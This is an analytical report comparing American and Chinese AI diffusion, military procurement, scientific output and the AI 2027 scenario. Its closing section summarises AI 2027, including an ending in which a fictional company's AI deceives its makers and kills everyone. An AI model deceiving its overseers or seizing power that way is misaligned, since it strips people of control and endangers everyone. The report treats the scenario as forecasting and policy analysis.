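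### Capability, price and automated research

A simple formula shows when wider use can make up for a weaker model. Let u be the share of a country's work that uses AI and s the share of time AI saves on that work. The total saving is then

G = u · s

Suppose country A's models save 25% of the time on 20% of its work, so G is 5%. Country B's weaker models save only 15% of the time, but on 40% of its work, so G is 6%. B gains more because its lead in use, a factor of two, is larger than A's lead in quality, a factor of about 1.7.

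The formula treats u and s as independent, but adoption may depend on capability. If firms will reorganise only for a saving of at least 20%, A's firms will adopt AI and B's won't, whatever targets their government sets. Better models may also take fewer skilled people to install, which would weaken the part of Ding's theory that relies on engineers. Ding accepts that the country that invents a technology often has a head start in using it.

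OpenClaw's spread in China suggests that skills still matter, at least for now. In May 2026 Fortune described engineers helping crowds of people set up the agent on their laptops, and a small industry of paid installers emerged. These people already wanted a capable agent, but many needed help installing it. Connecting one safely to a hospital's records or a factory's machines takes much more expertise.

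Cheap models might be good enough for most work. If so, a lead at the frontier would bring little economic advantage. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), by an analyst at a US congressional commission, argues that more people use China's open models because they are cheap, which helps developers improve the models and attract still more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a variant may have very few users, and American firms can download the same models, so China's lead in cheap models needn't become a lead in using them.

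Customers with difficult work still pay for the best models, which is probably one reason Chinese AI companies earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. China's smaller supply of inference compute could also limit its use of AI as people move from asking short questions to running agents for hours.

AI that does research poses a more fundamental problem for Ding's theory. A laboratory with thousands of AI systems doing research would barely register in a survey of users, yet it might discover a valuable drug or build a much better model long before most firms had adopted AI. The historical technologies Ding studied had no comparable ability to improve themselves.

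Most discoveries would still have to spread before they made a country richer. A new battery is worth little until factories can produce it, and China has more factories. Ding also limits the theory to long-run economic growth, and accepts that invention may matter more for prestige and military power. AI research fits the theory least well, because a laboratory can immediately use a better model to help build the next one. If each model speeds up development of the next and rivals can't copy the results quickly, one company could gain a large lead while the rest of its country was still learning to use last year's models.

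## Chinese army contracts and Pentagon programmes: the military gap

Armed forces, like firms, have to adopt AI before it can help them, but they publish much less about their progress. The best public evidence on China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is what it has tried to buy. For the United States, there are strategies, announcements and two conflicting court rulings from 2026. None of this shows how well either side's systems work in the field, so it can't be used to estimate a lag in months.

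### What the Chinese army tried to buy

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). They counted almost anything that involves AI or autonomy as AI-related, from language models and drones to logistics software and virtual reality. The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

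In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. CSET looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

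(The count for state-owned companies follows from their average contract value and the share of their notices without a price.)

The traditional arms makers still get the biggest contracts. CETC, a state-owned electronics group, won 90, more than any other company. But 243 of the 338 repeat suppliers report no state ownership, and two thirds of those companies started after 2010. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for software that helps officers make decisions.

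A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, work out satellites' orbits and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One request was for a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages. In many of the requests, the PLA sought to weaken American advantages at sea and in space.

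Most of the Chinese army's AI procurement requests had small budgets, and deadlines were often only three to six months. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that CSET researchers interpret this as Beijing trying out existing technology and betting that small gains will add up. That seems right, though many requests excluded companies less than three years old, which is odd if the army wants new ideas.

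A request shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that a second unit bought it. Probasco and colleagues say they can't measure adoption. Both collections leave out classified purchases. Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests doesn't give a success rate, because the two sets of documents don't match and the awards for early 2023 are incomplete. The trend in awards is a little clearer. The PLA published 1,249 award notices from May to December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, although McFaul and colleagues give the rise as 16%.

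Spending comparisons are even less reliable. The contracts come to about $270 million a year, or roughly a tenth of 1% of Chinese military spending. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. The 50-to-1 ratio between these figures is meaningless as a measure of the American lead because the Chinese figure covers only public contracts with a stated price. An earlier CSET study, from 2021, judged the PLA's investment in AI roughly equal to the US military's.

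American officials have better sources, but they publish few details. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), as stating that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American language models in 2024. That passage is about the model gap and gives no information about what Chinese soldiers use.

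### What the Pentagon has started

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to AI agents that help plan battles. It also required officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of public release and created a board that can waive the department's internal rules.

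The department had already given its staff general AI tools. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that at first offered Google's Gemini, to about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. It reported more than a million users within about two months. Like the count of Chinese chatbot users in the previous case, this figure measures how many people have tried AI but gives very little evidence of how much their work has changed.

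The most ambitious American plan is a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the command is being created because the purchasing system can't keep up with the technology. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

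Vincent (2026) obtained the one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon wants to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Even if the Pentagon keeps to this schedule, the first operations will come a year after the announcement, which is longer than most estimates of China's lag in AI models.

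### From a model to a military effect

Suppose a navy wants AI to find enemy ships in satellite images and pass their positions to a missile battery. It first needs data from real operations, such as thousands of labelled images of those ships in bad weather and under camouflage. Training data from the internet includes many images of cruise liners but very few of camouflaged frigates. The problem is worse for submarines because useful sonar recordings are secret.

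The system then has to run on a secure network. In the United States, an official must first grant an "authorization to operate", formally accepting the risk of connecting the software. CSET calls this process a major barrier to getting secure systems to the forces quickly, despite decades of attempts at reform. Engineers also have to link the software to the satellites and the missile battery, which may use different data formats and rely on radios that an enemy will try to jam.

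Testers must then find out how often decoys fool the system. Commanders need doctrine, meaning agreed rules for fighting with the system, including who may fire based on a machine's identification. Operators need enough training to notice when it is wrong. The November memo also touches on this step by setting a 4 December deadline for giving the services directions on career fields for robotics.

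The last requirement is that commanders trust the system to the right degree. Officers who trust it too little will check every result by hand and lose the time it was meant to save. Too much trust can be fatal, as it was during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, thinks the Pentagon's new autonomy command has earlier experience to build on. Besides Patriot, the Pentagon has Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. A US official told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

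A better model improves only one link in this chain. Say the software recognises a ship 90% of the time, the message gets through the jamming 50% of the time and the missile hits 80% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. A newer model that recognises 95% of ships raises it to 38%. A better radio link that gets 70% of messages through raises it to 50%. (The numbers are invented, and real failures aren't independent.)

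### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later worked on new technology at the Pentagon, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that two things decide which armed forces adopt a military innovation. The first is how much the innovation costs, which depends on the price of each unit and on whether a civilian market has already paid for the development. The second is how much the organisation has to change, and whether it can. Change is easier for forces that experiment a lot and define their job broadly, and harder for old organisations with settled habits.

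Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around them and used them better in the Second World War. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little but demands a different kind of organisation. Newer groups adopted it, but established ones such as the Provisional IRA never did. Horowitz concluded that expensive innovations favour rich, established powers and that cheap ones requiring a lot of organisational change can favour newcomers.

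Military AI increasingly looks cheap, because civilian companies have already paid to develop the models and small drones cost far less than jets. Where large sums do matter, the United States can't count on outspending China. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) covers a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the Pentagon does.

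The theory gives no clear winner on the last factor, organisation. The PLA runs thousands of quick trials, which Horowitz would count in its favour, but a trial changes little unless units reorganise around what they learn. The Pentagon is trying to reorganise with its new command, but it is one of the largest and most rule-bound organisations in the world. The theory's main weakness is that an army's ability to change is hard to measure beforehand. Historians can easily conclude afterwards that the navies that succeeded with carriers must have had this ability.

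### Why a few months' lead in models counts for little

A simple sum shows how a country can have the better model and the worse-equipped army. Let L be the number of months by which the American model comes first, and let a be the number of months each force needs to put a model of that quality to use. The American lead in the field is then

lead = L + a(China) − a(US)

If L is 6 months, the PLA needs 9 months and the Pentagon needs 18, the lead is −3 months, so the PLA has the ability three months earlier. Doubling the model lead to 12 months would put the United States three months ahead, while cutting the American process to 9 months instead would put it six months ahead. Nobody has published real values for a, and the PLA's three-to-six-month deadlines cover delivery of a product, not its use by trained units. The Pentagon's 30-day target similarly covers only access to a model, which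 is probably the easiest step.

Many military uses don't need a frontier model. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone has to find its target using an onboard computer that runs on a few watts of battery power. A single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, so the drone uses a small vision model trained for one job. A torpedo or a patrol boat may do the same. A six-month lag in competition mathematics doesn't affect such a model, which depends heavily on good training data and cheap, reliable chips.

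Even when the PLA wants language models, it often asks for modest ones. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model infrared and electromagnetic signatures. The laboratory planned to use a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the larger of the two. Other PLA units have asked for DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles, translate documents and analyse flight paths.

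DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA doesn't need the company's permission to use them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters (in the Taipei Times, 2025) couldn't verify all of them but found similar evidence in patents and purchasing notices. Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

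The Pentagon can download open-weight models too, but it is unlikely to trust Chinese ones with secret work. In December 2026, the best American model it could run entirely under its own control was probably Amazon's Ergo, which was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the PLA had better models for that purpose.

Hardware is a more serious limit for the PLA. For the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) searched more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and repeatedly found restricted Nvidia chips. Export controls had caused shortages but hadn't stopped the purchases. Sixteen chips are enough for one laboratory's experiments, but the PLA would need many thousands to give every headquarters a large model, and it would compete for them with Chinese companies that are also short of compute.

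### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States showed in 2026 that a country can lead in AI models while its military loses access to some of the best. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified American networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the two issues that TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* identifies as central to the dispute. When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

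Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in two courts, which ruled differently. In late August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the label was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). A narrower case was still pending in Washington at the time, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court there upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the decision to a broad reading of a law on federal supply chain security.

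Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to use Claude, and even Lin's order left it free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Both sides have a reasonable case on who should set limits on military use. A government doesn't want a company to decide which lawful operations its forces may carry out, and a company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable.

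The harm to the military from moving off Claude is easy to exaggerate, because the Pentagon also buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But staff who had built their work around Claude had to move it to another model, test it again and retrain people. They had six months to do this, which is about as long as China's lag on many public measures. The switch would not have changed a ranking of the two countries' best models.

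The PLA is less likely to have a public quarrel of this kind. Chinese companies have little power to refuse the state, and a company that has published a model's weights can no longer withhold the model. This makes the PLA's access to models more secure, but it also removes a source of warnings about what they do badly.

### Where the newest model can matter at once

Cyber operations are the main exception. Hacking units already work on computers, so they can use a model that finds software flaws immediately, without having to build it into a missile or drone. If one side's model finds a flaw that the other side's model missed, the first side can break in until somebody repairs it. American models did far better than Kimi K3 in the joint British and American hacking tests in July, and a lead of that size could matter a great deal in the first weeks of a crisis. The PLA clearly sees the opportunity.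 McFaul and Bresnick found a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range that had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

Some of the steps remain even here. Attackers often spend months getting into an important network before using that access, and governments usually want to approve an attack that could start a war. A new model speeds up the technical work more than the approval.

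Intelligence analysis is a similar case. Agencies collect far more text, audio and imagery than people can read, and a better model can translate and summarise it with few changes to how the agency is organised. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was probably already using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, partly because a Chinese defence contractor claimed to have supplied such a system. Recorded Future also thought the PLA was worried about how foreign counterintelligence services could use generative AI. The worry is reasonable, because a model that draws on the open internet will also take in whatever an enemy has planted there.

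For analysing intercepted messages, the compute gap may matter as much as the model gap. An agency that can run ten times as many copies of a slightly worse model will read more messages, although it may miss one that only the better model would have caught.

### An army without a recent war

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and border clashes between the two countries ended about a decade later. Chinese officers use the term "peace disease" for the habits that a long peace encourages. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle, with particular attention to joint operations, in which the services fight together. It draws on accounts from American, Japanese, Indian, Taiwanese and other personnel who have encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land.

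The PLA's own newspaper has complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI to support decisions partly because it hopes software can make up for officers it doesn't trust.

That may work for routine planning. In battle it could make matters worse, because an officer who can't judge a situation also can't tell when the software's assessment is wrong. The PLA also lacks data from real operations because it hasn't fought recently. Simulations and other countries' wars can supply some of the missing data, and in one request the PLA asked for software that could quickly translate Ukrainian documents.

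American forces have more experience than Chinese forces, but much of it comes from fighting opponents who couldn't jam their satellites or sink their ships. The US Navy hasn't fought a fleet of comparable strength since 1945. Data on trucks in the Syrian desert will be of limited use in finding Chinese missile launchers in a forest, so the American advantage is probably larger in organisation and trust than in data.

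### What would show who is ahead

Repeat orders would be better evidence than first requests. If several PLA units bought larger quantities of a system after a small trial, it probably worked. Researchers could look for such orders in the notices that CSET already collects. The Pentagon could publish the number of days between a unit's request for an AI tool and its approved use without revealing what any weapon can do.

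Exercises would provide even better evidence. An army could run the same exercise under heavy jamming, with and without AI, and compare how long it took to find targets and how often it picked the wrong ones. Both armies may have such results, but neither has much reason to publish them. Losses in a real war would be the most convincing evidence, but they would come too late to help prevent that war.

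The results would also have to concern a particular mission, because the two forces have different tasks. Around Taiwan, the PLA needs to find American submarines and carriers, and the US Navy needs to keep them hidden. If a small, old model trained on the right sonar recordings could find the submarines reliably, the PLA would gain more from it than from matching the best American chatbot. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, by Andrew Lohn, argues more generally that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a theory of how AI leads to victory.

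## Research papers and AI-made proofs: the gap in scientific output

Armed forces hide most of their results and scientists publish most of theirs, so scientific output ought to be the easiest of the five gaps to measure. Most counts of papers put China ahead. But in autumn 2026 American companies' models proved a series of famous mathematical conjectures, while the known Chinese results were fewer and mostly smaller. Which country leads depends on what "AI science" means:

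| Meaning | Usual evidence | Who leads | Main aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research about AI | Papers and citations | China in volume; nearly level among the most-cited papers | Training experts and originating methods |
| Science done with AI | Solved problems, new drugs and materials | The United States in mathematics; unclear elsewhere | Economic growth, health, weapons and prestige |
| Discoveries that improve AI | Mostly indirect, because companies keep the details secret | Probably the United States | Reaching AGI first |

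### China's lead in papers

In 2024 China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in computer science and the United States 7.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index that counts English-language work. The database listed no country for another 39%, enough to reverse the ranking. That unlabelled share jumped in 2024 while the American share fell by three percentage points, so some of the unlabelled papers may be American.

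Chinese papers also received 20.6% of citations, against 12.6% for American ones. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average American paper gets about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Most of that difference would disappear if the true American share of papers were still about 10%, as it was in 2023. The United States had 46 of the year's 100 most-cited papers and China had 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

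The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counts papers in the most-cited 10% of each field. In its 2026 update, it ranked China first in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025. China had just overtaken the United States in three fields, including natural language processing, which produced today's language models. ASPI says it measures research effort, which it treats as a sign of a country's future technological capability rather than its present one. That is reasonable in fields where universities do the most advanced work, but paper counts are a poor guide to language models, because the American companies that build the best ones publish little about them.

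The two rankings also assign credit differently. Stanford HAI gives every country involved in a paper a full point, while ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker* (2024) splits one point among the authors. If a paper has four authors in China and one in the United States, each country gets one point under Stanford's method, but under ASPI's China gets 0.8 and the United States 0.2.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

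On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

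One of the manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can achieve even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

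Then on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart according to 每日经济新闻's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For bigger tables, both are long sums of the same products, except that the determinant subtracts half of them. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody had found a quick way to compute the permanent. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n, the number of rows.

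Anthropic's proof shows that such a method needs at least about 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is a constant and the logarithm is base 2 (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Any power n^k equals 2^(k·log n). Because 4/3 is greater than 1, c·(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k·log n however large k is, so no power of n is enough. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still settles the conjecture (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

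A proof of VP ≠ VNP has strategic value mainly as evidence about models that outsiders can't test, such as the internal research version of Claude that produced Anthropic's proof. The result itself makes neither country richer or safer, because it shows that no quick method exists.

### The closest Chinese results

In October a team led by Xu Disheng of Great Bay University used a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026) called the conjecture the first world-class mathematical problem that a Chinese model had solved. In a smaller result, Moonshot's Kimi joined 124 points with 630 lines without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop, one line more than the previous reference record, according to 郑's *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」*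 (2026).

Kimi did this in TCSExam, a set of 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science from Moonshot, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. TCSExam reported on 5 November that no model tested could solve the open conjectures on its own, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared 18 days later. The exam was probably a fair test of the models available to its designers, but it could not show what American companies had in their laboratories.

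These dates don't reliably measure a lag, because they refer to different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says AI systems had already made significant autonomous contributions to mathematics by July 2026, which would put China at least three months behind. But Epoch was describing what AI had done largely by itself, whereas Xu's team worked with a model. Counting proofs doesn't help much either, because mathematical results differ in significance, as Epoch warns, and a count would give Kimi's extra line the same weight as VP ≠ VNP.

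Companies also choose what to announce. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in the summer, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. Chinese companies may have tried less hard, or used their computing power for products. A better comparison would test Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same 4,000 problems as OpenAI's model, with the same budget.

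Cost alone probably doesn't explain the difference. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars" to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But the ten summer results cost at most about $2,000 each in tokens, based on figures in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Large Chinese companies could afford either sum. They more likely lacked a good enough model, although a shortage of chips may have contributed to that.

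### Why published knowledge is a weak advantage

Two days after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared, China's Science and Technology Daily explained them to its readers, with comments from researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College London. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) also reports that both papers came with computer-checkable versions. A Chinese mathematician could download the papers and these versions and start work on the next problem on the same day as an American one.

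Some simple arithmetic shows what publishing does to a lead. Suppose developers in both countries know S published methods, and that American developers know a further a secret ones and Chinese developers b. The American advantage is

(S + a) − (S + b) = a − b

so the published methods cancel out. If American developers publish x of their secrets, and Chinese developers can use a share r of what they read, the advantage falls to a − b − r·x. With 10 American secrets, 6 Chinese ones and an r of 0.8, publishing five American methods would reduce the advantage from 4 to 0. The United States would meanwhile rise in every ranking of publications.

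The value of r depends on the reader. A laboratory needs skilled people to understand a method and often needs chips to use it. As AI-written papers get harder to follow, a laboratory may also need a good model to understand them. Moshkovitz, for example, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims scattered across the Unique Games paper. China's large research workforce, which the publication counts do reflect, should keep its r high.

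Some information leaks even when a discovery is unpublished. According to Axios, OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes after its researchers heard rumours that two similarly famous problems had been solved. Knowing that a problem is within reach helps a company decide where to use its computing power.

The same applies to discoveries that could improve AI. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Most of the calculations in a language model go into multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows, or a trillion when n is 10,000. An exponent of 9/4 would bring that down to about a billion, ignoring a constant factor. In earlier record-setting methods, that constant was so large that they were slower than ordinary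 ones on any table of practical size. If engineers made the new method practical, DeepSeek could use it as easily as OpenAI.

### When only one side publishes

American companies have become much more secretive. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data they were trained on or how long training took. Developers of all nationalities withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Industry alone wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 but only 6 in 2024. If that drop of 11 were entirely American, it would account for more than half of the 18 places the United States lost over those years. Part of China's gain in the rankings may therefore come from American companies publishing less of what they discover.

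Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still release detailed technical reports along with their weights. In the example above, if Chinese developers published all six of their secrets and American developers published nothing, the American advantage would grow from 4 to almost 9. By this reasoning, Chinese openness helps American laboratories, which can read everything Chinese developers publish without publishing anything themselves.

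The arithmetic omits the benefits to the publisher. A detailed report attracts recruits and customers, and outsiders may improve the method. It also teaches students everywhere to build models using Chinese methods. American secrecy keeps methods from American universities as well as from Chinese companies. Secrets also don't last, as OpenAI found with its first reasoning model. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, produced by rival companies, shared some ideas. For most methods, secrecy probably delays rivals by a few months, which matters most in a race to AGI.

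Code-breaking is different because a discovery can lose its value once the other side learns of it. A government that could secretly break a widely used cipher could read its rival's messages until the rival switched to another. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) expects American laboratories to release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking soon that won't endanger any system now in use. He has also heard rumours of more dangerous breaks but has no specific information. If they exist, they are worth far more to the United States than VP ≠ VNP, and no count of scientific output includes them.

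### From proofs to laboratories

Better models quickly lead to discoveries when researchers have access to them. Two teams at American universities submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day, and both credited the core ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to Scientific American. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. Such programmes could spread the American lead in models to many other sciences.

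Mathematics is the easiest case, however, since a mathematician needs little more than time, computing power and a way to check the proof. A chemist also has to make the molecule. Suppose a project takes T months of thinking and L months of laboratory work, and AI speeds up only the thinking, by a factor s. The project then takes

T/s + L

months. In the invented example below, country A's AI speeds up thinking 20-fold. Country B's speeds it up only 5-fold, but its laboratories work twice as fast.

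| Project | Without AI | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (10 months of thinking) | 10 months | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| Chemistry (4 months of thinking, 6 of laboratory work) | 10 months | 6.2 months | 3.8 months |

A is four times as fast in mathematics but slower in chemistry, and faster AI thinking alone could not get its chemistry project below six months. A could still catch up if its model chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, which would cut its time to 3.2 months. Whether a lead in models becomes a lead in the laboratory sciences may depend on how often AI can reduce the number of experiments needed, not just the thinking time.

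China may be in B's position in chemistry. eHangzhou's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026) reports that China accounted for 53% of the index's chemistry output in 2025 and the United States for 15%. The index counts articles in selected journals, so it measures laboratories only indirectly, and it leaves out the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on a code-sharing site. Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) reports that China ranked first in five of seven subject areas, but the United States led in health sciences. That lead could help American companies test AI-designed drugs, though it still takes months or years to find out whether a drug works in patients.

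Papers are an even poorer guide to a country's ability in manufacturing than in the laboratory. China ranks first in ASPI's count for advanced aircraft engines and has a large industrial base, but *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2026) uses those engines to show that highly cited research doesn't necessarily bring engineering skill or commercial success. China's C919 airliner uses engines from an American–French joint venture. An AI model might design a better turbine blade in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to cast it, run it for thousands of hours and persuade a regulator that it won't break.

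## AI 2027 and its critics: when months would decide

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI advances so fast that a lead of about six months settles who holds power. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has that lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A few months' lead in models is worth little, however, if every AI discovery needs years of factory work and testing before anyone can use it. Someone who finds the scenario likely should therefore watch frontier models and compute above all, while someone who doesn't has good reason to watch the other gaps.

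### From faster research to power

In AI 2027, OpenBrain first aims to automate its own research. In early 2026, its models speed up algorithmic progress by 50%, so a week of work produces what would otherwise take a week and a half. AI 2027 calls this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, but it covers only better training methods. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to these methods and the other half to more compute.

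Each better model raises the multiplier, and a higher multiplier brings the next model sooner. The multiplier reaches 3 by January 2027. The summary of AI 2027 puts it at 4 when AI can replace the best human coders, 25 when it can replace the best AI researchers, and 2,000 at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work. AI 2027 dates each stage by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it and dividing by the multiplier. A stage that would take people 50 months of research takes two months at a multiplier of 25. On these assumptions, OpenBrain goes from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of the year.

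A six-month lag then becomes a very large difference in ability. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain does as much algorithmic research in six months as people alone would do in twelve and a half years. This is an extreme version of the acceleration in the METR case.

In the final step of the argument, superintelligent systems would plan, hack and design weapons better than any human staff. The first country to have them would therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. AI 2027 predicts that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

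AI 2027 doesn't recommend racing. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain keeps going because China is close behind, and OpenBrain's AI, which has been deceiving its makers, kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model, makes its successors safer and still finishes ahead of China.

### Why compute is supposed to decide

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028 because it had fewer chips. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and that these shares would hold until 2027. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026, until one national project has 10% of the world total, while the leading American company has 15–20%. The fivefold national advantage therefore shrinks to 1.5–2 times where it matters, between the two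 countries' largest projects.

Epoch's October 2026 count, 72% and 10%, is close to those shares. There is less evidence of the pooling. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released competing models in 2026, which companies inside one national project would not do.

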